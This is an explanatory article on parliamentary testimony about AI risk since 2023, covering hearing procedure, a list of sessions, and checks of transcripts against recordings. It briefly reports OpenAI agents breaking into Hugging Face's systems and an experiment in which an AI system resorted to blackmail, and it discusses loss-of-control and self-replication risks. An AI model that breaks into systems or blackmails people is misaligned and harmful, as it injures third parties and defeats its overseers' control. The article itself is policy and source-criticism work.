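# Recorded legislative testimony on AI risk since 2023

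## What a hearing produces and which sessions matter

Legislative testimony on AI risk is what researchers, company heads and other witnesses have told parliaments about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Committees had heard about AI for years, but the volume of testimony rose sharply after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the US Senate. In September 2026 senators held a hearing on AI agents that had broken into another company's systems. Most of this testimony concerns ordinary policy issues such as jobs, privacy, elections and copyright. A smaller part concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death, human extinction or lasting loss of human control.

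Video, transcripts and written statements preserve much of a hearing. They come from different stages of it, so a claim missing from one may well appear in another.

### How a US committee hearing runs

Witnesses testify to a Senate committee only by invitation. *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a Congressional Research Service guide to arranging witnesses, says that committee staff look for candidates and often interview them, and that the chair then sends each witness a letter with the subject, the date and sometimes a limit on speaking time. Committees generally try to cover a range of views, but they may also decide to call witnesses from one side only. Senate rules let the minority party call its own witnesses on at least one day if most of its members on the committee ask. They seldom ask formally, because the parties usually agree on the witness list. A panel of three alarmed researchers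 may therefore reflect the committee's choices more than the balance of opinion in the field.

Most people invited to testify accept. If someone declines, the committee can issue a subpoena, an order to appear, though some committees need a majority vote to do so and others leave the decision to their leaders. Josh Hawley, who chaired a Senate hearing on "rogue" AI agents on 30 September 2026, told the room that Altman had declined to attend. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the hearing went ahead with five other witnesses. A minority party has even less leverage. In August 2026, House Democrats wanted AI company heads to testify under oath, but Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that only the Republican Speaker could make that happen.

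Before the hearing, the witness files a written statement, which is usually longer than the speech. The Congressional Research Service's guide on testimony, *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), puts the Senate's deadline at one day ahead, though individual committees usually ask for 24 to 72 hours. Few committees limit the statement's length. The service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) gives similar deadlines for the House and says that witnesses from outside government also had to disclose federal grants and contracts from the current and previous two fiscal years. As of 2015, this rule did not cover shares in an AI company, which would be the more relevant interest for this subject. Early filing lets staff read the statement and draft questions from it, so a senator's question may respond to a passage that nobody read aloud.

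Witnesses may then take an oath. Any senator can administer one, but most committees rarely ask for it at hearings on legislation and use it more at investigations and confirmations. The Senate Judiciary Committee customarily swears in its witnesses, and its *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) shows that it did so at Altman's first hearing. That document is an official print, the edited transcript that the Government Publishing Office issues, often many months after a hearing. An oath gives weight to a statement about what a company did or knew, but it adds little to a forecast, because a witness who sincerely expects disaster by 2030 and turns out to be wrong has not lied.

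The witness then gives an opening statement, nominally about five minutes long. Committees already have the full text, so they ask for a summary, which can be much shorter. In the print of the May 2023 hearing, Altman's speech begins on page 6 and the next witness's on page 7, while Altman's written statement fills thirteen pages.

Then members ask questions in timed turns. House rules guarantee every committee member five minutes with each witness, after which a committee may grant some members extra time, up to an hour in total, split equally between the parties. The Senate has no chamber-wide rule, though several committees have adopted limits, some of them also five minutes. Turns usually alternate between the parties by seniority, or go by order of arrival. Thirteen senators attended in May 2023, so one round at five minutes each would take more than an hour. Because the questioner,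 and quite possibly the subject, changes every five minutes, a witness may never get a follow-up on the most important point.

After a hearing, members can send witnesses questions for the record, which the witnesses answer in writing. The official print includes both the questions and the answers. Senator Thom Tillis is not listed among those present in May 2023, but he sent Altman questions. The three witnesses' answers take up about eighty pages, most of them a single attachment from Altman, compared with fifty-six pages for the hearing itself. Letters and reports from outside groups add some 1,300 pages, nearly all of them one report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group. The transcript of the spoken testimony is also edited, though for House hearings the rules allow only technical, grammatical and typographical corrections.

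Legislators also meet experts in settings that leave much less of a record. In 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, organised off-the-record meetings on AI for senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call this a consequential mistake; both work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had objected at the time. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a private briefing for 16 September 2026 with the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and two others, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026). A House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026 turned toward existential questions, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026). Such meetings may have changed opinions more than any hearing did. Anyone who was not at the private ones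 depends on what participants chose to say afterwards.

### Westminster and Strasbourg

British select committees take oral evidence, the UK term for spoken testimony to a parliamentary committee, as one part of an inquiry that can last a year or more. Anyone may send in written evidence. Witnesses usually give little or no opening speech before questioning, and the committee normally ends by publishing a report, to which the government replies. In a plenary debate in the European Parliament, the speakers are members of the Parliament and representatives of the European Commission and the Council of the EU. Outside experts do not speak, though they can appear at committee hearings. The political groups share out the time, and many members get only a minute or so. The verbatim report, the Parliament's published text of the debate in the languages spoken, is therefore good evidence of which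 parts of the risk argument politicians had taken up, but not of how a researcher would have put that argument or defended it under questioning.

### The catastrophic-risk argument in five steps

Testimony about AI catastrophe tends to give the argument in pieces. The argument mostly concerns foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and that others adapt to many uses. The final text of the European Union's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models" instead. The argument covers two kinds of harm, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means people using an AI system to do harm, for example by making a weapon. Loss of control means an AI system doing harm as it pursues aims its makers did not intend, when they cannot stop it.

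1. Very capable AI systems may come soon. Objection: success at tests and coding need not carry over to the rest of human work, and earlier forecasts of this kind failed.
2. People could misuse these systems, or the systems could pursue aims nobody intended. Objection: attackers can already find most of what a model would tell them, and software has no drives of its own.
3. Present methods cannot reliably prevent this. Objection: safety methods improve along with the technology, as they did in aviation.
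4. The harm could be vast and irreversible. Objection: accidents are likely to start small and leave time to respond, and the routes to extinction are speculative.
5. Competition stops developers from holding back, so law must act first. Objection: a national law binds only one country's developers and may hand the lead to others, China above all.

The objection to step 1 was much stronger in 2023. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) could tell senators that AI now writes almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, his former employer. His five-minute speech touches on all five steps, though it leaves out misuse and only hints at how large the harm might be.

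Step 2 contains two separate arguments, one about misuse and one about loss of control, and each needs its own version of step 3. The methods in doubt for misuse are the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests and the security that keeps thieves from copying it. For loss of control, they are the training that gives a system its aims and the tests meant to reveal when that training has failed. A witness can accept one argument and reject the other. The remedies also differ, since screening customers does nothing about a system that misbehaves inside the laboratory.

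The case for acting early depends on irreversibility, which is step 4. For most dangerous products, lawmakers can wait for damage and then make somebody pay, which is roughly what Hawley proposed in September 2026: "if you break it, you pay for it." Liability does deter, and it may well be the right tool for a hacked company or a damaged power grid, but it requires a court, a surviving victim and a defendant with enough money. Without step 4, there is still an argument for ordinary regulation, perhaps a good one, but no special reason to hurry.

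Suppose a sceptic gives each of the first four steps an even chance and treats them as independent. The chance that all four hold is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. Defenders reply that 6 per cent is a very high chance of something that might include extinction, which seems hard to resist if one accepts the number. They also reply that the steps are not independent, because a system capable enough to satisfy step 1 is probably also harder to control and able to do more damage. This second reply depends on evidence about how well control methods work as systems improve, which is a good part of what witnesses disagree about.

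### The main sessions, January 2023 to December 2026

The list includes hearings at which catastrophic risk was the subject and some at which it was conspicuously not.

- 25 January 2023, House of Commons Science and Technology Committee: Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen of Oxford, among others, for an inquiry into the governance of AI.
- 8 March 2023, House Oversight subcommittee: Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, among others, on whether the country was ready for AI.
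- 16 May 2023, Senate Judiciary subcommittee: Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, at the first of a series meant to "write the rules of AI".
- 13 June 2023, European Parliament plenary: members debated the AI Act on the eve of the vote on their negotiating position.
- 25 July 2023, Senate Judiciary subcommittee: Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, on principles for regulation.
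- 12 September 2023, Senate Judiciary subcommittee: Brad Smith of Microsoft, William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, after the subcommittee's leaders proposed a licensing scheme.
- 19 September 2023, Senate Intelligence Committee: Yann LeCun of Meta, Benjamin Jensen and Jeffrey Ding, on AI and national security.
- Autumn 2023, House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee: company, university and government witnesses, for an inquiry into large language models.
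- 12 December 2023, House Homeland Security subcommittee: Ian Swanson and other witnesses, on the department's part in securing AI, with an account by Miller (2023), in *House Hearing on DHS and CISA's Role in Securing AI*.
- 12 March 2024, European Parliament plenary: members debated the final AI Act the day before adopting it.
- 4 June 2024, Joint Economic Committee: four expert witnesses, in the transcript by Miller (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*.
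- 17 September 2024, Senate Judiciary subcommittee: Helen Toner and William Saunders, both formerly of OpenAI, with Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris, on what insiders had seen.
- 8 May 2025, Senate Commerce Committee: Altman, Smith, Lisa Su of AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, on winning the AI race.
- 25 June 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025): Jack Clark of Anthropic, Mark Beall and Thomas Mahnken, on why US AI must lead.
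- 10 September 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), which takes its year from the official print: Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, on the administration's AI Action Plan.
- December 2025, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*: Logan Graham of Anthropic and others, weeks after the company disclosed a Chinese espionage campaign that had used its model.
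- 14 January 2026, House of Representatives: Kratsios again, under fire from Democrats over state AI laws, as Lima-Strong (2026), in *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*, reported.
- 3 March 2026, Senate Commerce subcommittee: industry witnesses on care, factories and robots, at a session that Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* describes as a deliberate turn from doomsday scenarios.
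- 4 June 2026, House Homeland Security subcommittee: Sandra Joyce of Google, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, Jack Cable and Matthew Guariglia, on AI and cybersecurity, with a transcript by Hendrix (2026), in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.
- 11 June 2026, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026): Mike Flynn, David Feith, Will Rinehart and Sarah Myers West, on innovation and affordability.
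- 30 September 2026, Senate Homeland Security subcommittee: Kokotajlo, Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, the law professor Paul Ohm and Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos, after OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.
- 1 December 2026, the House Science Committee's *Innovation at Work* (2026): a subcommittee hearing on how AI improves American lives.
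- 3 December 2026, US Senate: Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia, on the diversion of chips to China.

From mid-2024 to mid-2026, the titles of American hearings lean heavily towards growth and rivalry with China. They reflect what chairs wanted to discuss, but the risk argument had not gone away. The day before the Banking hearing, Anthropic proposed that the government be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm (Huamani, 2026, *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence*).

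The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 brought AI risk back to congressional hearings. Hawley, who had been the senior Republican at Altman's 2023 hearing, opened an investigation. In a letter quoted in Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), he reminded Altman that three Anthropic researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. The September hearing took place in the same month that Amodei called on the industry to slow down, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

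Huang's House appearance on 1 December, in the same week as his Senate session, was a closed-door interview with members of two committees, as a photo caption in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) shows. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) refers instead to hearings in both chambers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 and gain the power to subpoena, so a chief executive who declined an invitation in 2026 may find it harder to decline the next one. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that lawmakers promise, including some that target AI companies.

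## Finding the recording and establishing what was said

The documents that come out of a hearing often disagree about what a witness said. Most of the differences are small, but some reverse the sense of a sentence, and a few give one person's words to another. For a hearing in Congress, this order of search works best:

1. Find the hearing's page on the committee's own website and play the video. The page also confirms the date, the title and the witnesses. If the video has gone, the broadcaster C-SPAN may have a recording of its own.
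2. Look for the official print on govinfo, the Government Publishing Office's website. Each print has a number. Altman's hearing of May 2023 is Senate Hearing 118-037, and the July 2023 hearing with Amodei, Bengio and Russell is 118-108.
3. If there is no print yet, use a rush transcript, which a news outlet or transcription service produces within hours or days, to find the passage.
4. Go back to the video for any word that matters, and note the time at which it occurs.

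The prints of the May and July 2023 hearings are both dated 2024, with no month. The May print therefore appeared seven and a half to nineteen and a half months after the hearing, and the July print five to seventeen months after. Anyone who quoted these hearings in 2023 was working from video, notes or rush transcripts.

Video is the best evidence of what was said because it records the speech directly. The printed record comes next, since it names every speaker and usually gets technical terms right, but the speakers may have had a chance to correct it. Rush transcripts rank below it, followed by automatic captions and the versions that participants publish themselves. Machine-written summaries come last because they replace most of the speakers' words.

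### US rules on statements and corrections

House Rule XI requires committees to keep "a substantially verbatim account of remarks actually made". The rule allows only minor corrections, which the person who made the remarks must authorise, so witnesses cannot use them to change the substance of their testimony. The Senate's standing rules require each committee to keep a complete transcript or recording of its meetings, including closed ones, unless a majority of its members vote not to. They do not limit corrections in the same way, so each committee decides what to allow. A printed Senate transcript is therefore slightly weaker evidence than a House one when an argument depends on a single word.

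House rules also require committees to post witnesses' written statements online no later than the day after the appearance, and Senate committees usually post theirs too. These statements are easy to mistake for spoken testimony. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's May 2023 file, the spoken hearing ends on page 56, and the rest consists of written statements, questions, answers and letters. In the July file, the spoken hearing ends on page 38. Anyone who finds a quotation by searching either file should check its page number before reporting that the witness said it at the hearing.

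### What text leaves out

Official prints remove signs of hesitation. When Blumenthal asked Altman in May 2023 whether independent laboratories should test AI models, Altman's answer begins with "Yes" in the print. In a version that HackerNoon published from YouTube's transcript, it begins with "Yeah", and the sentences after it contain an "um", an "uh" and a false start that the print omits. HackerNoon's text is a bad source for nearly everything else, but here it is closer to the recording. Only the video shows how long a witness paused before a difficult answer.

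The printed record preserves sound and images less well. Blumenthal opened the same hearing by playing a clone of his own voice. The transcript includes the words and a bracketed note that an AI-generated segment played, but it can't reproduce the resemblance to his voice, on which the demonstration depended. Another note records laughter without identifying who laughed. Long dashes show that one speaker interrupted another, though not how sharply. In the text version, a notice replaces an image on the title page. That omission matters little, but an image missing from a witness's statement could be a chart, and the PDF is the place to look for it. Nods and raised hands go unrecorded unless someone describes them aloud, which is one reason experienced questioners insist on a spoken yes or no.

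Readers of a transcript have to recognise irony for themselves. At a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held in April 2026, the AI researcher David Krueger put the risk from AI above 50 per cent if nobody acts. Sanders replied, "That is very comforting," according to the full transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. A person will recognise the irony at once, but a keyword search or an automatic summary may well miss it.

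Video is also incomplete. The camera usually stays on the speaker, so it misses the reactions of the other witnesses and most senators. Remarks made away from the microphone may be inaudible.

### Transcripts that mislead

Hendrix (2023) published *Transcript*, a rush transcript of Altman's hearing, the same day, with a warning to check quotations against the video. It names the speakers and is mostly accurate. It also includes the words of the oath, while the printed record only notes that the witnesses took it. But it changes Hawley's remark about AI capacities "under development" in the United States and China to "underdeveloped", which is nearly the opposite. It also has Blumenthal calling for "accountability, reliability", while the printed record has "accountability or liability". His next sentence is about holding companies liable for harm, which suggests the printed record is correct.

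Wrong punctuation can distort testimony as much as a misheard word. Blumenthal named Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, as a past mistake. In the print, he then says in a new sentence that forcing companies to think ahead and take responsibility "can be the most powerful tool of all". Hendrix and HackerNoon both ran the two sentences together, so Section 230 seems to be what makes companies responsible. A pause in his speech on the video should show where the first sentence ended.

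HackerNoon's text has far worse problems. According to a disclaimer, ChatGPT "improved and formatted" it, and some wording may have changed. It has no speaker names. Altman thanks the committee and introduces himself, and the next paragraph is Gary Marcus's attack on the big technology companies for a plan that "boils down to 'trust us.'" The rest of Altman's opening statement is missing, along with all of Christina Montgomery's and more than half of Marcus's. A reader who did not know the hearing would conclude that Altman had told senators his own company was "largely beholden to Microsoft". The mistake becomes clear only later, from a reference to "Sam" and Blumenthal's thanks to Professor Marcus.

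The gap may have arisen during copying or when ChatGPT reworked the text. The text reads smoothly across the gap, so nothing prompts the reader to check. Blumenthal also dated Altman's earlier job to 1914 before correcting himself to 2014. The print includes this slip, but the reworked text corrects it without marking the change. It also turns Marcus's sentence "Missions drift" into "Emissions drift".

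Transcripts from a senator's staff have a different weakness, which is that they often cover only that senator's turn, as do the clips that press offices post. The words may be accurate, but a question can refer to an answer given during someone else's turn. In May 2023, for example, Senator Dick Durbin reminded Altman that he had said "things can go quite wrong". A transcript of Durbin's questions alone would contain that phrase but not Altman's original sentence, which he had spoken to Blumenthal earlier.

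### "Quite wrong" and "terribly wrong"

Asked about his worst fears, Altman said that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", one of the best-known sentences in the record. Ten weeks later Bengio reminded the same subcommittee of this warning. The Senate Judiciary Committee's July 2023 print gives his version as "if this technology goes wrong, it could go terribly wrong".

Bengio named the right speaker and place but changed two words, "can" to "could" and "quite" to "terribly". The first change hardly matters, but the second makes the warning stronger. "Quite wrong" covers anything from serious trouble upwards, and some British readers will take "quite" to mean "fairly", while "terribly wrong" suggests disaster. In a speech that goes on to discuss severe risks and "rogue AIs", the stronger word makes the head of OpenAI sound closer to Bengio's own view than his sentence in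 May shows.

The May print is unlikely to be wrong about the phrase, because Durbin repeated "quite wrong" to Altman during the hearing and nobody objected. Witnesses can often correct their transcripts, and a company head might prefer a milder adverb, but here someone would have had to alter both passages. When a recording is hard to obtain, it is useful to check whether someone else in the room repeated the phrase.

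Bengio was loosely paraphrasing Altman, from memory or from notes, so it would be unfair to accuse him of inventing a quotation. The printed hearing record has no quotation marks in this sentence, although it uses them elsewhere when a speaker quotes someone. The paraphrase becomes a misquotation when a later writer puts "terribly wrong" in quotation marks and attributes it to Altman. The July hearing is best used as evidence of how Bengio understood Altman, or how he wanted senators to understand Altman.

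The July print also shows that official text can contain errors. In it, Blumenthal introduces Bengio as head of "Milo", while the heading above Bengio's own speech gives the institute's correct name, Mila. Blumenthal may have mispronounced it or the reporter may have misheard, and the video would show which.

### Tracing a summary of the Sanders panel

Machine-written summaries take more work to verify. Citizen Portal's *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (1 May 2026) described senators on the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) pressing witnesses about extinction. According to a notice on the page, AI wrote the article and AI makes mistakes. The article attributes a risk estimate of "a lot higher than 20%" to an unnamed researcher, and a warning about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to a "Doctor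 Zhang" in Beijing.

The date must be established first, because failing to find the event on the wrong day's schedule proves nothing. Citizen Portal dated this article 1 May and another on the same event 30 April. Pekingnology gave "Last Friday (April 30)", although 30 April was a Thursday. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reported from Washington that the event took place on the evening of Wednesday 29 April. It added that the Chinese guests joined at 7 a.m. on Thursday, their time, which explains most of the confusion.

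Sanders's 29 April event was not a formal hearing. congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), a copy of the official schedule, lists the Senate committee meetings planned for that day, including a closed session of the Intelligence Committee, but none for the HELP Committee. A late addition is possible. But the HELP Committee's website lists Bill Cassidy as chair and Sanders as ranking member, the senior member on the minority side, who cannot call a committee hearing on his own authority. Sanders did not present the event as a hearing. His office's *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation* announced that he was "bringing together" scientists, and its later press release, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, referred to scientists he had "convened" at the Capitol. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) called it a discussion,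 and one of the panellists, in *On today's panel with Bernie Sanders*, called it a "public appearance".

Citizen Portal's article nevertheless describes "committee members" citing risk estimates and a "chair" summing up, and it mentions that the excerpt contains no motions or votes. In the transcript, Sanders thanks people for coming out that night and starts asking questions, and nobody takes an oath. The HELP label probably comes from his position on that committee. The site's other article, *Sen. Sanders panelizes experts who say runaway AI could threaten humanity* (2026), correctly described a panel that Sanders convened, but the site filed it under the same committee.

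An informal panel produces no official print and no questions for the record, and a false statement there carries no risk of perjury. It also doesn't show that a Senate committee chose to examine extinction risk, although the first headline implies that one did. Sanders told the audience that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat. A comment under the panellist's post directs readers to Sanders's YouTube account for the recording.

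"Doctor Zhang" is Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The sentence Citizen Portal quoted, beginning "Without scientific evidence of how to secure ourselves", appears under Zeng's name in Pekingnology's transcript. A third-party copy of the video's captions, *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, spells his name "Zang", and Citizen Portal's other article gives "Zhang Yi" with the correct institute. Searching by institution is safer when the spelling of a name varies this much.

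The first article also refers to a "Doctor Tsai" and notes the inconsistency. The name appears where Sanders sums up Zeng's answer and asks whether he has understood it, so "Tsai", like "Zhang", refers to Zeng and not to Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, the other speaker from Beijing.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the researcher who went above 20 per cent. Sanders had asked whether Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating in giving a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Tegmark replied that people giving such estimates were "sugarcoating it" and added, "I think it's likely to be a lot higher than 20% risk". He meant the risk that "we basically end civilization as we know it". He attached a condition, which Pekingnology's version gives as "if we steam ahead with completely unregulated AI", while the captions have "you" instead of "we". Until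 someone checks that word against the video, it is best to quote the words on which the two versions agree.

Citizen Portal's article blurs this in two ways. Tegmark gave his "professional opinion, based on a paper" that his group had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The article attributes the estimate to the paper and says the risk "could be" that high, which turns a personal judgement into something like a research finding and weakens "likely" to "could". The article also presents his figure as a correction to Hinton's, though the two men were not estimating quite the same event, since civilisation as we know it could end with most people still alive. The article omits Krueger's higher figure, which was above 50 per cent.

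Captions are poor evidence for names. In this copy, NeurIPS has become "Nurups", and the logician Kurt Gödel has become "God". Yet captions can include words that a careful human transcriber removes. Sanders read aloud from the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development, and in the captions he says "And most importantly" before its question about nonhuman minds that might replace us. Pekingnology's human transcript omits those words, perhaps because he had added them himself, but they are good evidence of which danger worried him most. It also omits the word "cheerful", which somebody says in the captions after Tegmark's story of an AI system that resorted to blackmail in an experiment.

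Participants also tidy transcripts. Xue's institute, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, posted what it called a transcript of his answers in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). It describes AI as a change that "we must try our best to learn how to embrace", while Pekingnology's transcript and the captions both say "learn how to cope with". Because those two agree, "cope with" is the more likely wording, and the institute may have posted his prepared notes. But the institute's version can help with other passages. On Chinese regulation, Pekingnology has Xue advising against heavy punishment "when it may not work", while the institute's text has "when nudge may work", which makes better sense and sounds similar. That wording needs to be checked against the video.

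### Meetings without a public recording

Some meetings have no available recording. Schumer's nine AI Insight Forums, held for senators between September and December 2023, were off the record. The eighth, on 6 December, dealt with long-term risk and "doomsday scenarios". Many participants supplied short written statements, which Schumer's office published. Each statement is good evidence of its author's position at the time and of what senators and their staff had the chance to read, but it doesn't show whether the author said any of it aloud, whether a senator asked about it, or whether anyone in the room disagreed.

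Participants' accounts fill some of the gap. After the first forum, Schumer told reporters that he had asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and that everyone had raised a hand. He hosted the forum and wanted legislation, so his account deserves some caution, but he gave it publicly and the company heads in the room could have contradicted him. Even if accurate, it reveals little about participants' views on catastrophic risk, because someone who wants only a labelling rule for deepfakes could have raised a hand, as could someone who wants to halt development. Matching accounts from participants who want different policies are stronger evidence of what was said than two accounts from the same side, especially if both describe something that embarrasses them.

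Even less is on record about the Senate briefing planned for 16 September 2026. According to Stan, who credited the news to Axios, Hinton, Tegmark and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra were to address senators of both parties for an hour. This is an advance notice, so it isn't evidence that the briefing took place. The planned length does limit how much could have been said, since three speakers sharing an hour would have averaged at most twenty minutes each, and less if senators asked questions.

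Their public statements allow a reasonable guess at what they planned to say. Tegmark had told Sanders on video in April that the danger was far above 20 per cent, and it would be odd if he had softened in private without any public sign. There is no similar basis for guessing which senators came, what they asked or whether any changed their minds. Hawley's hearing on rogue AI agents followed two weeks later, but the timing does not establish a connection, because a senator who worried about loss of control at that hearing could have got the idea from the Hugging Face breach, the April video or a newspaper.

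## Comparing a witness's speech with the written statement

Witnesses have about five minutes to speak, so they have to cut most of the written statement. After establishing the wording of the speech, a researcher can compare it with the written statement to see what the witness left out and whether the wording of the remaining claims changed.

A reader can compare the two by splitting the written statement into claims and looking for each one in the speech. A claim is anything that could be true or false, or any proposal that a legislature could adopt or reject. It is kept if it appears in the speech with the same force and dropped if it is missing. It is strengthened if the spoken version commits the witness to more, for example because a "probably" has disappeared, and weakened if it commits the witness to less. Anything that appears only in the speech counts as added. Conditions and hedges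 need their own entries, because losing a few words there can change a claim more than losing a page elsewhere.

Comparing the word counts of the speech and the written statement helps a reader judge how much an omission proves. A witness who speaks a tenth of what he wrote will leave out nearly everything, so one missing claim proves little. Changed wording is usually better evidence, because the witness, or whoever drafted the speech, was working from the written sentence and changed it.

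It also matters which text came first, and dates on copies can mislead. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) thanked senators for the chance to testify "today", but OpenAI's copy is marked "Submitted: June 22, 2023", five weeks after the hearing. His written answers to senators' questions have that date, so somebody at OpenAI probably put it on the statement by mistake. The Senate Judiciary Committee's downloadable copies of Amodei's and Bengio's July 2023 statements have file names that include 26 July, the day after they spoke. But Blumenthal told the witnesses on the 25th that he had read their testimony, so the texts came before the speeches.

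### Amodei, July 2023

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) has about 2,550 words. Amodei's opening statement, as the Senate Judiciary Committee printed it, has about 840. It is close enough to the written testimony that a reader can pair most of its sentences with sentences in the written text.

| Claim | Written statement | Opening statement | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict standards may slow AI | "A substantial slowdown", perhaps a necessary one | Absent | Dropped |
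| Why build AI at all | Benefits; adversaries would otherwise take the lead; the best remedies need powerful AI | Benefits only | Weakened |
| Long-term risks and policy | Hard to approach directly, so begin with nearer risks | Absent | Dropped |
| Tests for escape from control | Safety tests could cover it | Absent | Dropped |
| AI and biological attack | Substantial risk in two to three years without guardrails | Same risk and dates, no condition | Strengthened |
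| When to test models | During development and before release | Before release | Weakened |
| Threat to humanity | "At least potentially real" | A category of risk, with no view on whether it is real | Weakened |
| Speed of progress | Three growth rates | Absent | Dropped |
| Scarce expertise now protects against attack | Implied | Stated outright | Strengthened |
| The country can manage the balance | Absent | "Confident" that it can | Added |

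Amodei's speech left out a warning from his written statement that strict standards might slow AI development substantially. The statement introduced the warning with the words "It is worth stating clearly". He argued that developers find AI systems hard to control even when they put safety first, so a slowdown "may be a necessary outcome". This was the most awkward sentence in the statement for a company that sells AI. In the next sentence, he hoped that companies would instead race to be the first able to deploy such systems safely.

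In the written statement, he also asked why anyone who thought the risks so severe would develop the technology, and he gave three reasons. The benefits would be profound if developers could mitigate the risks. If the United States gave the technology up, its power would pass to "adversaries who do not share our values". The best protections against powerful AI often require powerful AI, so a company at the frontier is well placed to develop them. In the speech, he kept only the benefits, in a new sentence about why he founded Anthropic. He mentioned adversaries near the end, when he spoke of keeping the national lead from them, but not as a reason for building AI.

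Amodei told senators that he would concentrate on medium-term risks because they combined "imminence and severity". In his written statement, he added that long-term risks are too abstract and distant for policy to address well, so governments should practise on nearer ones. He left this out of the speech, so somebody who heard only the speech might conclude that he thought loss of control unimportant. The written statement shows that his focus was tactical, and in it he noted that he had signed a public statement on these risks.

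In the biological forecast in his written statement, Amodei said AI systems might fill in all the missing steps in two to three years "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". His speech left out that condition, which turned a warning about inaction into a plain prediction. He also made a stronger claim about attacks in the speech, telling senators of more people able to "carry out" attacks, where he had written of more people with "the technical capability" for a large one. A later correction to the transcript is unlikely to explain the missing condition, since Amodei would have had more reason to restore it than to remove it. The written version is the better one to use for scoring the forecast later.

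Amodei left the condition and the point about escape from control out of his opening statement, but he raised both before the hearing ended. In the final round, Hawley asked each witness for one or two recommendations. Amodei asked for testing, named 2025 and 2026 as the years to aim for, and said that without restraints in place "we're going to have a really bad time". He also proposed tests for autonomous replication, meaning an AI system copying itself without human help, which covered most of what he had written about escape.

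Amodei based his forecast on growth rates. He wrote that one can roughly measure an AI system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. He put the yearly growth in chips at two to five times, the doubling time of their speed at one to two years, and the growth in algorithmic efficiency at two times a year. Together these give roughly a sixfold to twentyfold increase each year. Over two to three years, the total increase could be from about 30-fold to 8,000-fold. In his speech he kept the phrase "straightforward extrapolation" but left out the figures, so listeners could not tell how wide the range was. He did not explain in either text how much of this increase would become skill in biology, which is the weaker part of the argument.

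### Bengio's four factors

Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, filed about 5,400 words before his biography and spoke about 620. He kept his framework of four factors that governments can influence:

- access, or who may use powerful systems and under what rules;
- alignment, or whether a system does what its operators intend;
- raw intellectual power, which depends on algorithms, computing resources and data;
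- scope of action, or how much harm a system can do through people or over the internet.

When Bengio spoke to senators, he kept more of his written framework than of the severe measures attached to it. In writing, he called the alignment factor "misalignment" and included under it a ban on powerful systems "that are not convincingly safe". He told senators only that systems should act as intended. He had also proposed using criminal law to restrict or prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities, but in speech he proposed only to "restrict AI systems with unacceptable levels of risk". He shortened his written proposal for a treaty, with a UN agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to "international regulatory frameworks". He wasn't concealing the ban, since he published the four factors with the ban included on his own website that day.

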